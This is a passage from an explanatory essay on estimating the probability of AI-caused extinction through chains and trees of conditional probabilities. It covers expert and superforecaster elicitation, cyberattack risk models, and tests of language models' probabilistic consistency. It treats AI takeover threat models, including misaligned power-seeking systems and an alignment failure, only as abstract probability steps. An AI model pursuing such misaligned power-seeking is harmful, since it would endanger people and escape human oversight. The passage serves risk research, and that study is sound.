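| By 2070, AI investment is high but safety is lagging | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| By 2070, no aligned artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists | 0.8 | 1.5 |

The 13.4 comes mostly from one superforecaster, who gave the event a 0.5% chance but would raise the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. The path through this event has a probability of 0.5% × 10%, or 0.05%. A chain would include only that path, which is half of the forecaster's 0.1% total. The other half comes from futures where the event doesn't happen.

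More surprisingly, the last row shows that the experts would become more worried if there were no aligned AGI by 2070, while the superforecasters would become less worried. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took this as a sign that there would be no AGI at all. A chain can't reveal this difference because scorers never say what they would think if a step were false. The difference also shows why the conditions on Carlsmith's third step matter. Anyone who forgets to assume that APS systems are feasible may treat the failure to build safe ones as evidence that the risk is lower.

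Seven of the superforecasters then considered all 16 combinations of four of the events happening or not happening. They gave each combination a probability, making the total 100%, and estimated the risk of extinction in each. A spreadsheet showed them the overall risk their answers implied, so they could see at once if it looked wrong. The average answers implied a risk of 0.94%. The risk would be 10.7 times higher if all four events happened, and 0.3 times as high if none did.

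One of the four events was that experts judge extinction-level pathogens to be feasible soon. Another was that AI accidentally kills more than a million people and the world doesn't respond effectively. The superforecasters gave a 2.82% chance that both would happen, and a 6.21% risk of extinction if they did. Multiplying these gives about 0.18%, so a chain built from these two events would have left out more than four-fifths of the total risk they forecast.

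Working through combinations may also change people's estimates. Between the first survey and this one, two of the seven raised their overall estimate about fourfold, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. But the surveys were at least seven months apart, so those two may have been reacting to the news.

The study's main purpose was to find useful questions, and it had some success. On average, the superforecasters would learn nine times as much about extinction from the answers to its questions about 2030 as from the answers to popular AI questions on forecasting sites. But only four to six experts answered each question in the table, and the differences between individual questions were not statistically significant.

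### Risk models built from experts' answers

The number of probabilities in a full tree grows quickly with the number of steps. Six steps that can each succeed or fail produce 64 combinations, which require 63 probabilities, while a chain needs only six. If each step depends only on whether the one before it succeeded or failed, the estimate needs 11.

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) describes an AI-assisted cyberattack on a large company in six steps, from the number of attackers to the economic damage. The probabilities in the middle steps are conditional on the attacker completing the earlier ones. The researchers asked experts about only one of these probabilities, which involved malware, and told them to assume that the attacker's phishing emails had already worked. Because the question included this assumption, the experts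 didn't have to remember what an earlier label meant.

A later study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, requires much more from its experts, who follow a procedure called IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). They give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess and their reasons, then answer again in a second round. For one model, of ransomware attacks on smaller businesses, each expert estimates ten risk factors at five levels of AI ability, or 50 estimates in all. The process takes weeks or months.

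Asking experts for a low and a high value is meant to reduce overconfidence. It doesn't ensure that they are imagining a world where the assumptions hold, since someone can give an honest range for the unconditional probability instead. A reader can check this better from the experts' written reasons, by seeing whether they fit the assumptions.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* lists two ways to represent dependence between steps. A Bayesian network is a diagram of which events affect which, with conditional probabilities for each event. A copula is a formula that combines unconditional probabilities into a joint probability, using a separate measure of how strongly the events depend on each other. With a copula, experts could give unconditional probabilities, which seem to come more naturally, but someone would still have to estimate the strength of the dependence.

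### Tests on language models

Language models could make large sets of conditional estimates much cheaper. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) already uses them as simulated experts alongside a human panel. This will help only if the models' answers are consistent with each other, which researchers have begun to test.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested whether models' forecasts follow the chain rule. They asked models for P(A), P(B | A) and P(A and B) in separate queries and checked whether the product of the first two equalled the third. They also ran a three-event version. A set of answers failed if it was at least as inconsistent as giving an event a 50% chance of happening and a 60% chance of not happening. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed the two-event test on 41% of questions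 from prediction sites and 66% of questions based on news articles. It failed the three-event test on 30% and 54%, respectively.

Models that broke the chain rule less also made better forecasts. The correlation between violations of the two-event rule and forecasting error was 0.92 on the prediction-site questions and 0.71 on the news questions. This is partly because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's answers to make them more consistent, its forecasts didn't reliably improve. However, they tried this only with other rules, such as that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add to 100%.

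Newer models do well on easy consistency tests but still contradict themselves on harder ones. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), most models followed the rule that an outcome can't be less likely than another outcome that implies it. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) measures contradictions by the profit a gambler could guarantee by betting against a model's forecasts. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, answered 14 related questions about a share price on each of 100 occasions. It would have lost an average of 0.2% of the money staked, more than rounding can explain.

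Models can give more consistent probabilities when they see their earlier answers. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked three models related questions about future events. In separate conversations, the answers usually broke basic rules of probability in more than half the cases. In a single conversation, the failure rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma 4. The students Evans and colleagues tested were also more consistent when they saw related statements together.

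But a model that can see its earlier answers may just calculate the number that fits, as most of the superforecasters apparently did, so agreement is weak evidence of good conditioning. It makes sense to ask the questions separately to look for contradictions, then show all the answers together so the forecaster can resolve them.

In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested seven recent models against the law of total probability, using separate queries. A typical problem gave the track records of several news sources, and the model had to judge whether a source was careful and whether its report was true. The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were within 2 percentage points, on average, of the weighted averages of their conditional answers. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger contradictions that remained when Potash reworded the questions. Longer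 reasoning didn't make the answers more consistent.

The problems had known solutions, so Potash could also check accuracy. Where a model's answers were badly inconsistent, its direct answers had two to five times the error they had where its answers were consistent. In the cases with large inconsistencies, the weighted average was closer to the truth than the direct answer 64% of the time for Gemini and 28% of the time for Haiku. So when a person's product and direct estimate disagree, there is no general reason to trust one over the other. These were short problems with all the evidence supplied, and forecasts about 2070 are much harder.

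### When the early steps come true

Time offers a stricter check. Once everyone accepts that APS systems are feasible and that the incentives to build them are strong, the first two numbers drop out of the product. Carlsmith's other four give

40% × 65% × 40% × 95% ≈ 10%

and the superforecasters' medians from May 2023 give

58% × 25% × 5% × 40% ≈ 0.3%

The second figure is a rough guide to the group's view, because the product of medians is generally not the median of the products, but the same calculation works for any individual's scores. If the numbers were conditional, the scorer has already said how worried they would be in this situation. A scorer who now rejects the figure must either name something else they have learned or admit that the old numbers were not conditional.

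Often the scorer will have learned more than that the steps came true, because they will also know how the steps came true. The old figure was an average over early and late arrivals, and the scorer now knows which happened. This can justify a higher figure, but Bayes's theorem limits the rise, as it did for shared causes. The new figure can't exceed the old one divided by the probability the scorer would have given the new evidence, assuming the first two steps. Suppose a superforecaster goes from 0.3% to 3% and explains that the systems arrived very early. If the forecaster had thought such an early arrival 30% likely, those futures alone would have contributed 30% × 3%, or 0.9%, to the old figure, which was only 0.3%. A tenfold rise is consistent only if the forecaster would have given the evidence at most a 10% chance.

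The superforecasters' median forecasts for AGI were 12% by 2043 and 40% by 2070, so roughly 30% of the probability of AGI by 2070 fell before 2043. If they expected similar timing for APS systems, an arrival before 2043 could raise the 0.3% to no more than about 1%. To go higher, they would need further evidence, such as a serious alignment failure in those systems.

There is no matching limit on how far the figure can fall, but a scorer who lowers it should still give a reason. For instance, someone who accepted Carlsmith's 10% and now says 2% might cite a new training method that makes alignment easier. They should then be able to say how much it lowers their probability for step 3.

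Scorers can make this check harder to evade by writing down beforehand what they would believe if the systems arrived in 2030, 2045 or 2060. They also need to agree on what would count as an arrival. Carlsmith says his steps aren't precise enough for a prediction market, so a scorer who dislikes the implied figure could deny that step 1 has come true. The questions in the conditional trees study have detailed resolution rules. McCaslin and colleagues suggest going back to the forecasters when the first questions resolve in 2030, to see whether they change their estimates as much as they said they would.
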